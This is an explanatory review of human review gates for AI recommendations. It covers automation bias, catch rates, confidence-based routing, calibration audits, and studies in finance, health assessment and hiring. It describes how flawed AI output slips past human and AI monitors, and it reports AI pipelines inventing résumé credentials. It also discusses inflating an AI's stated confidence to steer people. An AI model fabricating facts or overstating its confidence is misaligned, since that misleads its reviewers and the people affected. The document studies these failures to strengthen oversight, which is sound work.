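# Human review of AI-generated recommendations: where checkpoints catch polished but flawed output

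## What a review gate is and how its performance is measured

In human review of AI-generated recommendations, a person examines what an AI system proposes before anyone acts on it. The proposal may concern a loan, a job applicant, a diagnosis or a benefits claim. The reviewer is meant to guard against the system's mistakes, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. A lot depends on the stage at which the person reviews the proposal and what information they can see at that point.

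### A purchase, step by step

Suppose a company needs 2,000 office chairs and uses an AI system to choose the supplier. The system gathers price lists, quotations and contracts from suppliers A, B and C. It extracts the prices and terms, compares the offers and writes a recommendation, and the purchasing software then places the order. This sequence of steps is called a pipeline. A review gate is a point in the pipeline where work stops until a person approves, corrects or rejects what the system has produced so far.

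In this example, an extraction error could put the wrong supplier first. Supplier B charges £80 a chair on orders of 5,000 or more and £95 on smaller orders. The system extracts only the £80 price, so it ranks B ahead of A at £90 and C at £92, with an apparent saving of £20,000 over A. The company's order is too small to qualify for the £80 price, so buying from B will cost £10,000 more than buying from A.

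| Where the check stands | What the reviewer has in view | Prospects of finding the £80 error |
|---|---|---|
| On the sources | The suppliers' documents, before extraction | None, since the error does not exist yet. A missing or outdated price list could come to light |
| On the extracted facts | A short list of prices and terms, ideally beside the passages they come from | Good, if the reviewer reads B's price list |
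| On the comparison | Three suppliers side by side, with totals and a ranking | Poor, because the arithmetic is right. An odd weighting of price against delivery time would stand out |
| On the finished recommendation | A page of prose that names B and gives reasons | Poor, unless the reviewer goes back to the price list |
| In an audit after the order | The invoice and the delivered chairs | Very good, but too late for this order |

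A final review is a single gate on the finished recommendation. A midpoint review is a gate on the extracted facts or on the comparison, both of which later steps build on. Stage-gated review puts a gate at each step where an error would change the decision. The audit may be the only way the company learns which errors got past its gates, though it is not strictly a gate itself because no step waits for it.

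By the time the final reviewer sees an output, the system has already made a chain of choices, most of them out of sight. EDPS points out that if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Review also depends heavily on what the person can see. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), retells the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff uncovered the reactor core partly because faulty instruments showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. The person approving the chairs can face both problems. The £80 is a false reading, and a delivery charge that the system never extracted is an omission, meaning something the output should contain but does not. Nothing on the page points to the missing charge.

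Early gates also have limits. A reviewer checking forty extracted terms in March may not know which of them will determine the ranking, and cannot object to a bad argument that the system has not yet written.

### Four jobs under one name

"A person reviews it" can mean several things. The lightest is approving, where the reviewer reads the case for supplier B and decides whether it is acceptable. Verifying against sources means opening B's price list and finding the row for an order of 2,000. This is slower, but it is the only job a reviewer might do before the order that reliably shows that the £80 figure is wrong. Correcting means replacing £80 with £95 and rerunning the comparison, because otherwise the recommendation is still based on the old figure.

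Taking responsibility for an order means answering for it afterwards, which a person can do without having checked anything. Crootof and colleagues list several roles for a human in the loop besides correcting errors, including justifying a decision, being accountable for it, and adding friction to a process that would otherwise run too fast. A signature gives a company somebody to blame, but it does not change how many flawed orders go out.

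Even a reviewer who has found an error may not feel free to act on it. The EDPS notes that people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system proves right, or because they feel less expert than the machine. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement is substantive rather than a formality, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes. Of the two, effectiveness is the one an organisation can measure.

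### Counting what a gate catches

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective oversight. They analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks where an observer has to tell a signal from noise. For a review gate, the signal is a flawed output, and three quantities describe how well the gate performs.

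The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs, or of individual errors, that the gate stops or corrects. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer rejects or wrongly changes. Residual error is any error that remains after review.

Take 100 recommendations, of which 10 are flawed. The reviewer stops 6 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%. That leaves 85 recommendations that pass, 81 sound and 4 flawed, so 4.7% of what the company acts on is still wrong. In general, if *f* is the flawed share before review, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

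residual error rate = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

which here is 0.04 / 0.85.

None of these numbers means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The residual rate can also mislead. If only 5 of the AI's 100 recommendations had been flawed and the reviewer had approved all 100, the residual rate would be 5%, almost the same as above, even though the gate stopped nothing. A fair comparison for the reviewer in the example is someone who rejects 15 recommendations at random. That person would stop 1.5 flawed recommendations on average, while the reviewer stopped 6.

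The catch rate also depends on what is counted. If a recommendation contains three wrong facts and the reviewer fixes two, the catch rate per error is 67%, but the order may still go to the wrong supplier.

All of this assumes that someone knows which 10 were flawed, but in a working office nobody does. The company knows only about the 6 that its reviewer stopped and any others that show up later on an invoice. Researchers therefore use planted errors, which are known mistakes they put into the material to see whether reviewers find them.

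### Automation bias

Reviewers often do not look for errors they could find. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. The idea comes from control rooms and cockpits, and predates language models by decades.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where a computer had taken over control and the operator's remaining job was to watch it and step in when it failed. She thought this job was close to impossible. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it was installed to decide faster and take more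 into account than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. An operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the computer's steps to find the source of the disagreement unless the computer works by methods and at a pace that a person can follow.

Only part of this applies to the chairs. A purchasing recommendation doesn't change during review, so the reviewer can check the price list if given the time. But the reviewer can still slip from checking the decision to judging whether it looks acceptable.

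*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured the effect by comparing the mistakes of people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the instruments were always right.

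Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events, while students with it missed 2.44, or 41%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the followed directives commission errors. In the chair purchase, overlooking the delivery charge that the system left out is an omission error, and accepting the £80 is a commission error.

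The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But a person who followed the aid blindly would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing as a review gate. They caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures, a catch rate of 47%, but made errors on about 5 of the 88 events it got right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They were undergraduates with a joystick task competing for their attention, so the 41% can't be assumed to hold in a purchasing office.

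A second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to how often participants followed wrong directives or missed events, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each directive. Training that explained the bias itself reduced the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not change the number of missed events.

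In a 2010 review that Crootof and colleagues cite, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias together as problems of attention. On this kind of account, the reviewer of the chairs would never open the price list, or would look at it without taking it in, rather than compare it with the £80 and choose badly.

### Why rare errors slip through

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, which makes each one harder to catch. Evidence for this effect of rarity comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with a known cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. Fourteen radiologists read them as real cases. Later, six of the fourteen read all 100 in a laboratory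 session, where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six laboratory readers.

The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. They explain that a cleaner experiment would not be feasible because radiologists would notice if half the patients in a screening clinic suddenly had cancer.

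*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the task of finding a target among other items. When targets were rare, observers demanded more evidence before reporting one, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from anything else, did not reliably change. Small studies tended to show the largest shifts, possibly because of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller than the pooled one. The shift was also larger when observers learned after each search whether they had been right, which reviewers at work seldom do.

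People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, and it is a plausible inference that people reviewing recommendations do the same with flaws. False alarms are another reason to expect this. With the same 60% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate, a reviewer who sees 1,000 recommendations, only 10 of them flawed, rejects 105, and 99 of those were fine. Anyone in that position will learn to object less, which lowers the catch rate along with the false alarm rate. An experiment in which half the outputs contain planted errors therefore probably overstates how well reviewers perform in routine work. To measure that performance better, Evans and colleagues suggest adding known cases to routine work as a standing audit. A company could do the same with its supplier recommendations.

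### Polish is not correctness

Polished output is fluent, well-formatted, confident text, whether or not its content is right. The paragraph recommending supplier B would read just as well with £80 as with £95. Crootof and colleagues mention a language model that produced a convincing conversation about being sentient, and equally convincing ones about secretly being a squirrel and a Tyrannosaurus rex.

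Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until things are beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A wrong price in a tidy supplier table is a less obvious failure than a blank cell. Assured wording is also different from calibrated confidence, which is stated confidence that matches how often the system is right. Of the cases to which a calibrated system gives 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct. Some pipelines use confidence scores for routing, which means deciding whether a person looks at each recommendation, and this routing is only as reliable as the scores.

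### What each kind of evidence can answer

Decision models use given catch rates, error rates and costs to work out who should check which recommendation, so their results are only as good as those inputs. Controlled experiments can supply some of them. Researchers plant the errors, so they know exactly what reviewers missed, and they can move the gate or change the wording to see whether the catch rate changes. Observing live systems can show whether people behave the same way in routine work, with a queue and few errors in it, but the true number of errors is usually unknown. Tests of automatic checks measure whether a score or a second model can pick out flawed recommendations before a person sees them. Surveys record what reviewers believe they do, public failures show which errors got past everyone at least once, and professional rules set out reviewers' duties, but none of these three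 sources can be used to calculate a catch rate.

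## Decision models of who should check which recommendation

### What a second gate adds

Suppose an AI produces 10 flawed recommendations and the final reviewer catches 40% of them, so 6 get through. The company then adds a midpoint review that catches 50%. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the midpoint review leaves 5 flawed recommendations and the final reviewer catches 40% of those, so 3 get through. But if the final reviewer catches only errors that the midpoint reviewer also catches, 5 get through, one fewer than without the midpoint review.

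The relevant measure is the share of errors that both reviewers miss. If their miss rates are 0.5 and 0.6, that share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when the misses are independent and 0.5, the smaller of the two rates, when they overlap fully.

Some overlap is likely even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 5 of the 10 errors are easy, and the midpoint reviewer catches 80% of them and the final reviewer 70%. The other 5 are hard, and the reviewers catch 20% and 10%. The overall catch rates are still 50% and 40%, but now 3.9 errors get past both reviewers instead of 3, and nearly all of them are hard.

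Fluent text makes this worse when both reviewers read it. In the chair purchase, a midpoint reviewer might read an AI-written summary of supplier B's terms instead of B's price list. Both reviewers would then see £80 in a well-written sentence and have nothing that contradicts it. A midpoint reviewer with the price list open can catch errors that the final reviewer can't.

Automatic checks can share a blind spot in the same way. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose publishers computed each figure twice, using programs with different languages and data structures. The programs agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both programs relied on the same misreading of the source catalogue's status codes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers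 of the same scientific paper tended to raise much the same criticisms, so a second or third reviewer often added little. Human teams don't reliably solve this problem either, as Skitka and colleagues found with their two-person crews.

A further check helps more if it looks for a different kind of error. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with separate AI critics for code, charts and finished output. Users still rejected 7.9% of the output that passed these checks. The paper estimates that another layer as effective as the output critic would cut this only to 6.7%, and it recommends adding critics that target new types of error instead. The evidence for that advice is thin, since the chart critic accounted for just 7 of 392 interventions by the code and chart critics. But the paper attributes the remaining failures to information the system did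 not have, such as what the user had meant to ask for, so more critics reading the same material would not have found them.

Even the figure of 3 remaining errors may be too low. It depends on the final reviewer still catching 40% of the errors left after the midpoint review has halved their number, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Comparing a person with the AI, case by case

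A company can choose which recommendations a person sees instead of adding checkpoints for every one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose a rule for this choice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026. Their model covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The same steps work for deciding whether a recommendation is sound.

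The AI gives each case a probability *x* that the recommendation is sound, and the model assumes that *x* is calibrated. If the company just follows the AI, approving when *x* is above one half and rejecting when it is below, it will be right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, the larger of the two numbers. For example, it approves at *x* = 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and it rejects at *x* = 0.10 and is right 90% of the time.

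*V*(*x*) is how often people decide such cases correctly when they see *x* and can also use whatever else they know or can look up. Under the rule, a person should decide if *V*(*x*) is larger than max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, and otherwise the AI's answer should stand without review. The company can estimate *V*(*x*) by showing people the AI's number and counting how often they are right. It doesn't need to know why people do well or badly at a given *x*, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of distrust, laziness and expertise.

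Catch rates and false alarm rates translate directly into this framework. For a recommendation that the AI favours, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *a* is right with probability

*V*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *x*)*c*

which beats the AI only if *c*/*a* is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*). Take a reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate. The ratio is 6, so this reviewer improves on the AI up to *x* = 6/7, or about 86%. Beyond that the reviewer spoils more sound recommendations than they stop flawed ones.

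The table uses this reviewer for 100 illustrative cases. The AI gives 60 of them a 95% chance of being sound and the other 40 a 60% chance.

| Who decides (illustrative numbers) | Right among the 60 cases at 95% | Right among the 40 cases at 60% | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| A person decides everything | 53.1 | 31.2 | 84.3 |
| The AI decides the 95% cases, a person the rest | 57 | 31.2 | 88.2 |

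Of the 60 confident cases, 3 are flawed. On average, the reviewer would catch 1.8 of these but also reject 5.7 sound ones, which is the basic argument for letting confident cases through. Doing so also shortens the reviewer's queue and raises the share of flawed cases in it to 40%, compared with 19% across all 100 cases. The higher share should help if people catch a smaller proportion of errors when errors are rare.

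In the model, automation is worthwhile only because people make errors. A person who combined *x* perfectly with their own knowledge would never do worse than the AI, since they could always copy its answer. The calculation also treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues show that the method can handle other objectives, but their experiment measures accuracy.

### The fact-checking experiment

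Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule on statements drawn from Wikipedia, some of them false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. To calibrate its raw scores, the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. Participants saw these percentages, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a larger prize.

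In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people did better than the AI and were right 62% of the time. But when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

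The researchers used these results to predict how five policies would perform, and in September 2024 they tried all five on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's percentage | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its percentage for each case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
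| People decide everything and see the AI's percentage | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three percentages, for likely false, uncertain or likely true | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. For the two routing policies, the method partly guarantees this agreement, because the prediction and the result both score the automated statements at the AI's calibrated accuracy. The last two rows are a harder test, since people there saw different information from the participants in the first stage. The last row has the largest error, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people, which the model doesn't account for.

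Routing beat people with AI help by only 2.6 points and the AI alone by only 1.6. Once routing was in place, showing people the AI's percentage on the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because the AI's percentage carries little information in those cases.

People's failure to follow the AI when it was confident looks like the opposite of automation bias. In a further analysis, the researchers traced most of this failure to people's overconfidence in their own judgments. 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. So a confident AI can make people check less without making them follow it more reliably.

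If people under-use a confident AI, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this could raise accuracy to 74.7% as long as people took the exaggerated numbers at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below what unexaggerated numbers achieve.

The researchers also estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's percentage, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if the AI decided alone. These estimates combine the new model's scores with the behaviour of the 2024 participants, so they assume people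 would respond the same way to a given percentage from a much better AI.

The main limitation for polished recommendations is that participants saw only a percentage, rather than a page of fluent argument for one answer. They also learned the correct answer after each statement, which reviewers at work rarely do. Their tendency to override the AI may therefore not carry over to an office where the AI writes the case for a particular supplier.

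### Radiologists and double counting

An experiment with professionals led to a similar conclusion about who should decide. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the readings against the combined judgement of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

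Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but it moved their answers towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Having the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' judgement by 4%.

In the researchers' best-fitting model, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a rare disease at 30%. That sounds high for a rare disease, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more worried. But the radiologist may already have seen and discounted the shadow that produced the 30%. The researchers estimate that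 in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's figure as independent would have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction.

This is the same problem as two gates that miss some of the same errors, except that the overlap is between the reviewer and the AI. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what happens when people ignore this overlap. If the person and the AI know mostly different things, AI advice helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

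Overlap is also a problem for the fact-checking model, which assumes that *V*(*x*) depends only on the AI's percentage. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. In their experiment the overlap was small, with correlations of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. It would be much larger for a reviewer who reads only the AI's finished page. That reviewer has almost no other evidence and can hardly be expected to beat the AI at any level of confidence.

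The radiology study values human time at $10 a reading and examines who should handle each possible case of airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything. If it costs enough, people should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Both experiments therefore favour giving a case to either a person or the AI, and both find little benefit in combining them. The causes differ, since the fact-checkers overrated themselves while the radiologists underrated the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice. They also leave open whether the result holds for generative AI, since their system was an image classifier that output probabilities.

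### When the confident cases are wrong

Under the rule, nobody checks polished errors made with high confidence, because they look least in need of checking. Even with perfect calibration, one in twenty of the cases at 95% confidence is flawed and goes unchecked. The rule lets these errors through to avoid a larger number of false alarms.

The loss is much larger when calibration is poor. Suppose the 60 cases stated at 95% in the earlier example are really sound only 80% of the time. Then 12 of them are flawed instead of 3, and the routing policy's total drops from 88.2 to 79.2. Routing was the best policy, but it now does worse than having the same reviewer decide all 100 cases, which would give 81.6. The company's screens would not show that this had happened.

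The reviewer's accuracy would also fall. On calibrated cases at 95%, this reviewer is right 88.5% of the time. If only 80% of the cases are sound, the figure falls to 84% even though the reviewer works the same way, because they are better at approving sound recommendations than at catching flawed ones. If they also believe the 95% and check less carefully, catching only 20% of flawed recommendations and wrongly rejecting 5% of sound ones, they would be right 80% of the time, no better than the AI.

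*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this relaxation. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. By the paper's formula, a reviewer who thinks 5% of drafts are wrong should spend about 9 minutes checking each one, and a reviewer who thinks 20% are wrong should spend about 16. If 20% are in fact wrong, the first reviewer will miss four times as many errors as the second.

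Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs against company filings. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the 40. When Lijo told it the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Warning the reviewer that the 3% was unverified barely helped. The test used a single AI model whose instructions included the costs of checking, so the result is only suggestive about people, but the fact-checkers' shorter times are consistent with it.

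Agarwal and colleagues call calibration a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with a sample of AI scores and correct answers can recalibrate. They had almost 42,000 statements with known answers, and few purchasing departments have a comparable sample. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. It also points out that calibrating each step of a pipeline does not calibrate the whole. If four steps are each right 95% of the time, fail independently and all have to be right, the final recommendation is right about 81% of the time. A pipeline that reports only the last step's confidence would produce almost exactly the gap in the example.

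Some routing models make even stronger assumptions. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that the scores are calibrated and the reviewers are always right, though it advises checking calibration before choosing a threshold.

### Recalibration, audits and stakes

The most direct fix is to recalibrate the system's stated confidence on held-out cases, which have known answers and weren't used to build or tune the system. If the company checks 400 recommendations with a stated confidence of 95% and finds 320 of them sound, it should treat "95%" as 80%. That is below the 86% at which the example reviewer stops being useful, so these cases now go to a person.

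A modest number of human checks can be enough if the company only wants to know how accurate the AI is overall. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), 200 human-checked answers were enough to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on an exam-style benchmark with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. This required spreading the checks across confidence levels in proportion to how many answers fell in each, since splitting them equally gave an error of about 4.6 points. Estimating accuracy separately at each confidence level requires more checks.

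Recalibration can also hide a type of case in which the AI is less reliable. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations rated at 95% are sound, the calibration looks perfect. But if 100 of the 1,000 involve volume discounts and only 80 of those are sound, a tenth of the cases contains two fifths of the errors. The company would have to suspect that discount cases were different before it could calibrate them separately. It would also need to recalibrate whenever it changed the AI model or suppliers changed their documents.

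A random audit of confident cases can pick up problems that nobody suspected. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents in which people examine a random subset of the labels accepted by consensus, to measure what the paper calls the silent error rate. A small audit can detect serious miscalibration. In 60 randomly chosen cases with a stated confidence of 95%, a company should expect about 3 errors if that figure is accurate and 12 if the true rate is 80%. Proving that errors are very rare takes a much larger audit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases are wrong, the company needs 299 audited cases in a row without an error. Lijo gives the rule of thumb that certifying an error rate of *q* takes about 3/*q* clean audits.

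An audit works only if the auditor can find the errors, which requires checking the sources. Even that can fail, as in the satellite case, where the team corrected its counts by reading the catalogue's documentation but still misread two codes. An audit of 60 cases also doesn't help customers or suppliers affected by cases outside the sample.

There is an argument for mandatory review of expensive decisions, however confident the AI is. The example reviewer stopped 1.8 flawed recommendations among the 60 confident cases and wrongly rejected 5.7 sound ones. Review therefore does more harm than good if both mistakes are equally harmful, but it is worthwhile if a missed flaw is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. Ordering from the wrong chair supplier costs £10,000, while a false alarm might waste an hour of somebody's time.

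Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, turns this reasoning into a threshold. A person should review a case if the AI's chance of being right is below

1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

where *r* is the share of such cases still wrong after review, *k* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. Suppose review leaves 2% of cases wrong and costs £30, including time lost to false alarms. If an error costs £10,000, the threshold is 97.7%, so a recommendation at 95% goes to a person. If an error costs £600, the threshold is 93% and the same recommendation goes through. No single confidence cutoff suits both orders. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, and the formula still needs an honest estimate of the AI's accuracy.

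The formula also shows a limit to mandatory review. If reviewers leave 5% of cases wrong, the threshold cannot exceed 95%, however large the loss. Sending those reviewers a 95% recommendation for a £10 million order would add cost without reducing errors. The company would first have to improve the review, for example by giving the signer the supplier's price list.

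## Experiments that move the checkpoint

A company can improve a weak final review by giving the reviewer better evidence or by moving the review closer to the step where errors arise. Few experiments have tested moving the review. In some of them, nobody reviewed anything at the checkpoints, and in others the researchers changed the software along with the checkpoints, so the headline numbers don't isolate the effect of earlier human review.

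### How an early error travels

A wrong number is easiest to catch when it can be checked against its source, before other claims depend on it. Singh and Pawar (2026) give an example from financial analysis in *The Hallucination Snowball*. One AI extracts Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. A second AI calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and a third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. A fourth, which has no source documents, approves the report because it is internally consistent. A person who doubts the supply chain explanation at that point has to find the original filing and redo the calculation.

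To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage of a four-stage pipeline and asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims in each stage's output. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the extracted facts, 60.4% in the calculations, 53.2% in the written analysis and 50.9% in the edited version. GPT-4o had no source documents, so it judged the claims by plausibility, much as a hurried final reviewer would.

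Part of the decline may be harmless, because some planted numbers disappear before the final report and can't be flagged there. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, about 39% had dropped out by that point. Automatic checks between the stages also removed far more errors than one check at the end, but this was partly due to the experiment's design, since the end check could not correct what it found.

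### A comparison with assumed catches

The most direct comparison of checkpoint positions comes from health technology assessment, which informs decisions about whether a treatment is worth paying for. In *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, presented at the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026, Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues examined 100 intermediate outputs from an AI-assisted workflow covering ten cancer treatment scenarios. The outputs included research question definitions, extracted evidence, comparisons with other treatments and citations. Experts found errors in 40 of them and graded 14 as material, 21 as moderate and 5 as minor.

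| Review strategy | Errors left, out of 40 | Material errors left, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 40 | 14 |
| Final review | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint review, after extraction and the choice of comparisons | 14 | 0 |
| Stage-gated review | 0 | 0 |

Dhaundiyal and colleagues calculated these numbers without observing reviewers at the four different gates. They decided in advance which gate could reasonably catch which type of error, and apparently counted every such error as caught. The result is closer to a decision model than to an experiment, although the errors in it are real. Once every type of error has a gate that could catch it, the zero for stage-gated review follows almost automatically. The calculation does not account for reviewers who get tired, skim, or wrongly reject any of the 60 correct outputs.

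The ranking of midpoint and final review also depends on these assumptions. The study counted 26 errors that a midpoint reviewer could catch and 16 that a final reviewer could catch. If midpoint reviewers actually caught fewer than 62% of their 26, while final reviewers caught all 16 of theirs, final review would catch more errors.

Final review stopped 13 of the 14 material errors but only 3 of the other 26, so moving the gate to the midpoint mostly removed less important errors. The study reports that stage-gated review took more expert involvement but gives no times, so it is unclear whether the improvement was worth the extra work. All six authors work for Evalueserve, a research-services firm that may benefit if clients pay for more expert review. They call for a prospective study that has two people judge each error independently, records actual review times and compares expert effort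 with errors avoided.

### A human gate in a hiring pipeline

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, put a real reviewer between two stages of a pipeline that rewrites a résumé to suit a job description, uses the new résumé to write interview questions, and gives feedback on the candidate's answers.

Suppose the job requires a project management certificate that the candidate doesn't have, and the first stage adds one to the résumé. The second stage then generates a question about how the candidate used their certified training on a difficult project. The candidate answers from real experience, and the third stage produces feedback suggesting they say more about the certificate. The feedback fits the question, and the question fits the rewritten résumé, so someone who reviews only the feedback has no reason to open the original résumé, the only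 document that would expose the invention. The candidate might then face the same question in a real interview. Takano describes how errors can spread this way but reports measurements only for the rewritten résumés, so the experiment doesn't show how often an invented credential reaches the later stages.

The experiment used ten synthetic résumés, each paired with two job descriptions. Each pair went through the pipeline three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs in total:

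- In the automatic condition, the stages ran without human review.
- In the guardrail condition, the prompt for the first stage also contained strict factual rules. A guardrail is an instruction in the AI's prompt meant to prevent a type of error, and this one forbade unsupported additions and inflated qualifications.
- In the human review condition, the prompt was the same as in the automatic condition, but the pipeline stopped after the rewriting so that a reviewer could correct the résumé. It stopped again after the interview questions.

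An AI model from a different company then counted the claims in each rewritten résumé that the original did not support. Résumés in the automatic condition averaged 6.80 such claims. Human review cut the number from 6.88 to 2.82, a 59% drop. The guardrail alone reduced it to 0.92.

The reviewer's success varied with the type of error.

| Type of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed |
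|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a made-up name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Credential, tool or experience on a list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claim, such as an inflated role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" before a skill | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claim with no support | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

An invented name is obvious in a résumé that never had one, but a reviewer can notice a missing "basic" only by comparing the sentence with the original, because it still reads well without the word. New claims were the largest category of error and one of the two hardest to correct, so the catch rate is much lower per résumé than per error. Of the 58 résumés that had at least one unsupported claim before review, only 14 had none afterwards.

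Takano argues that the human gate prevents almost all invented identities and almost all claims that the job description invites. The finding on invented identities is based on six cases, and a reviewer who catches only 60% of such errors would catch all six about 5% of the time. The guardrail condition also had no invented identities.

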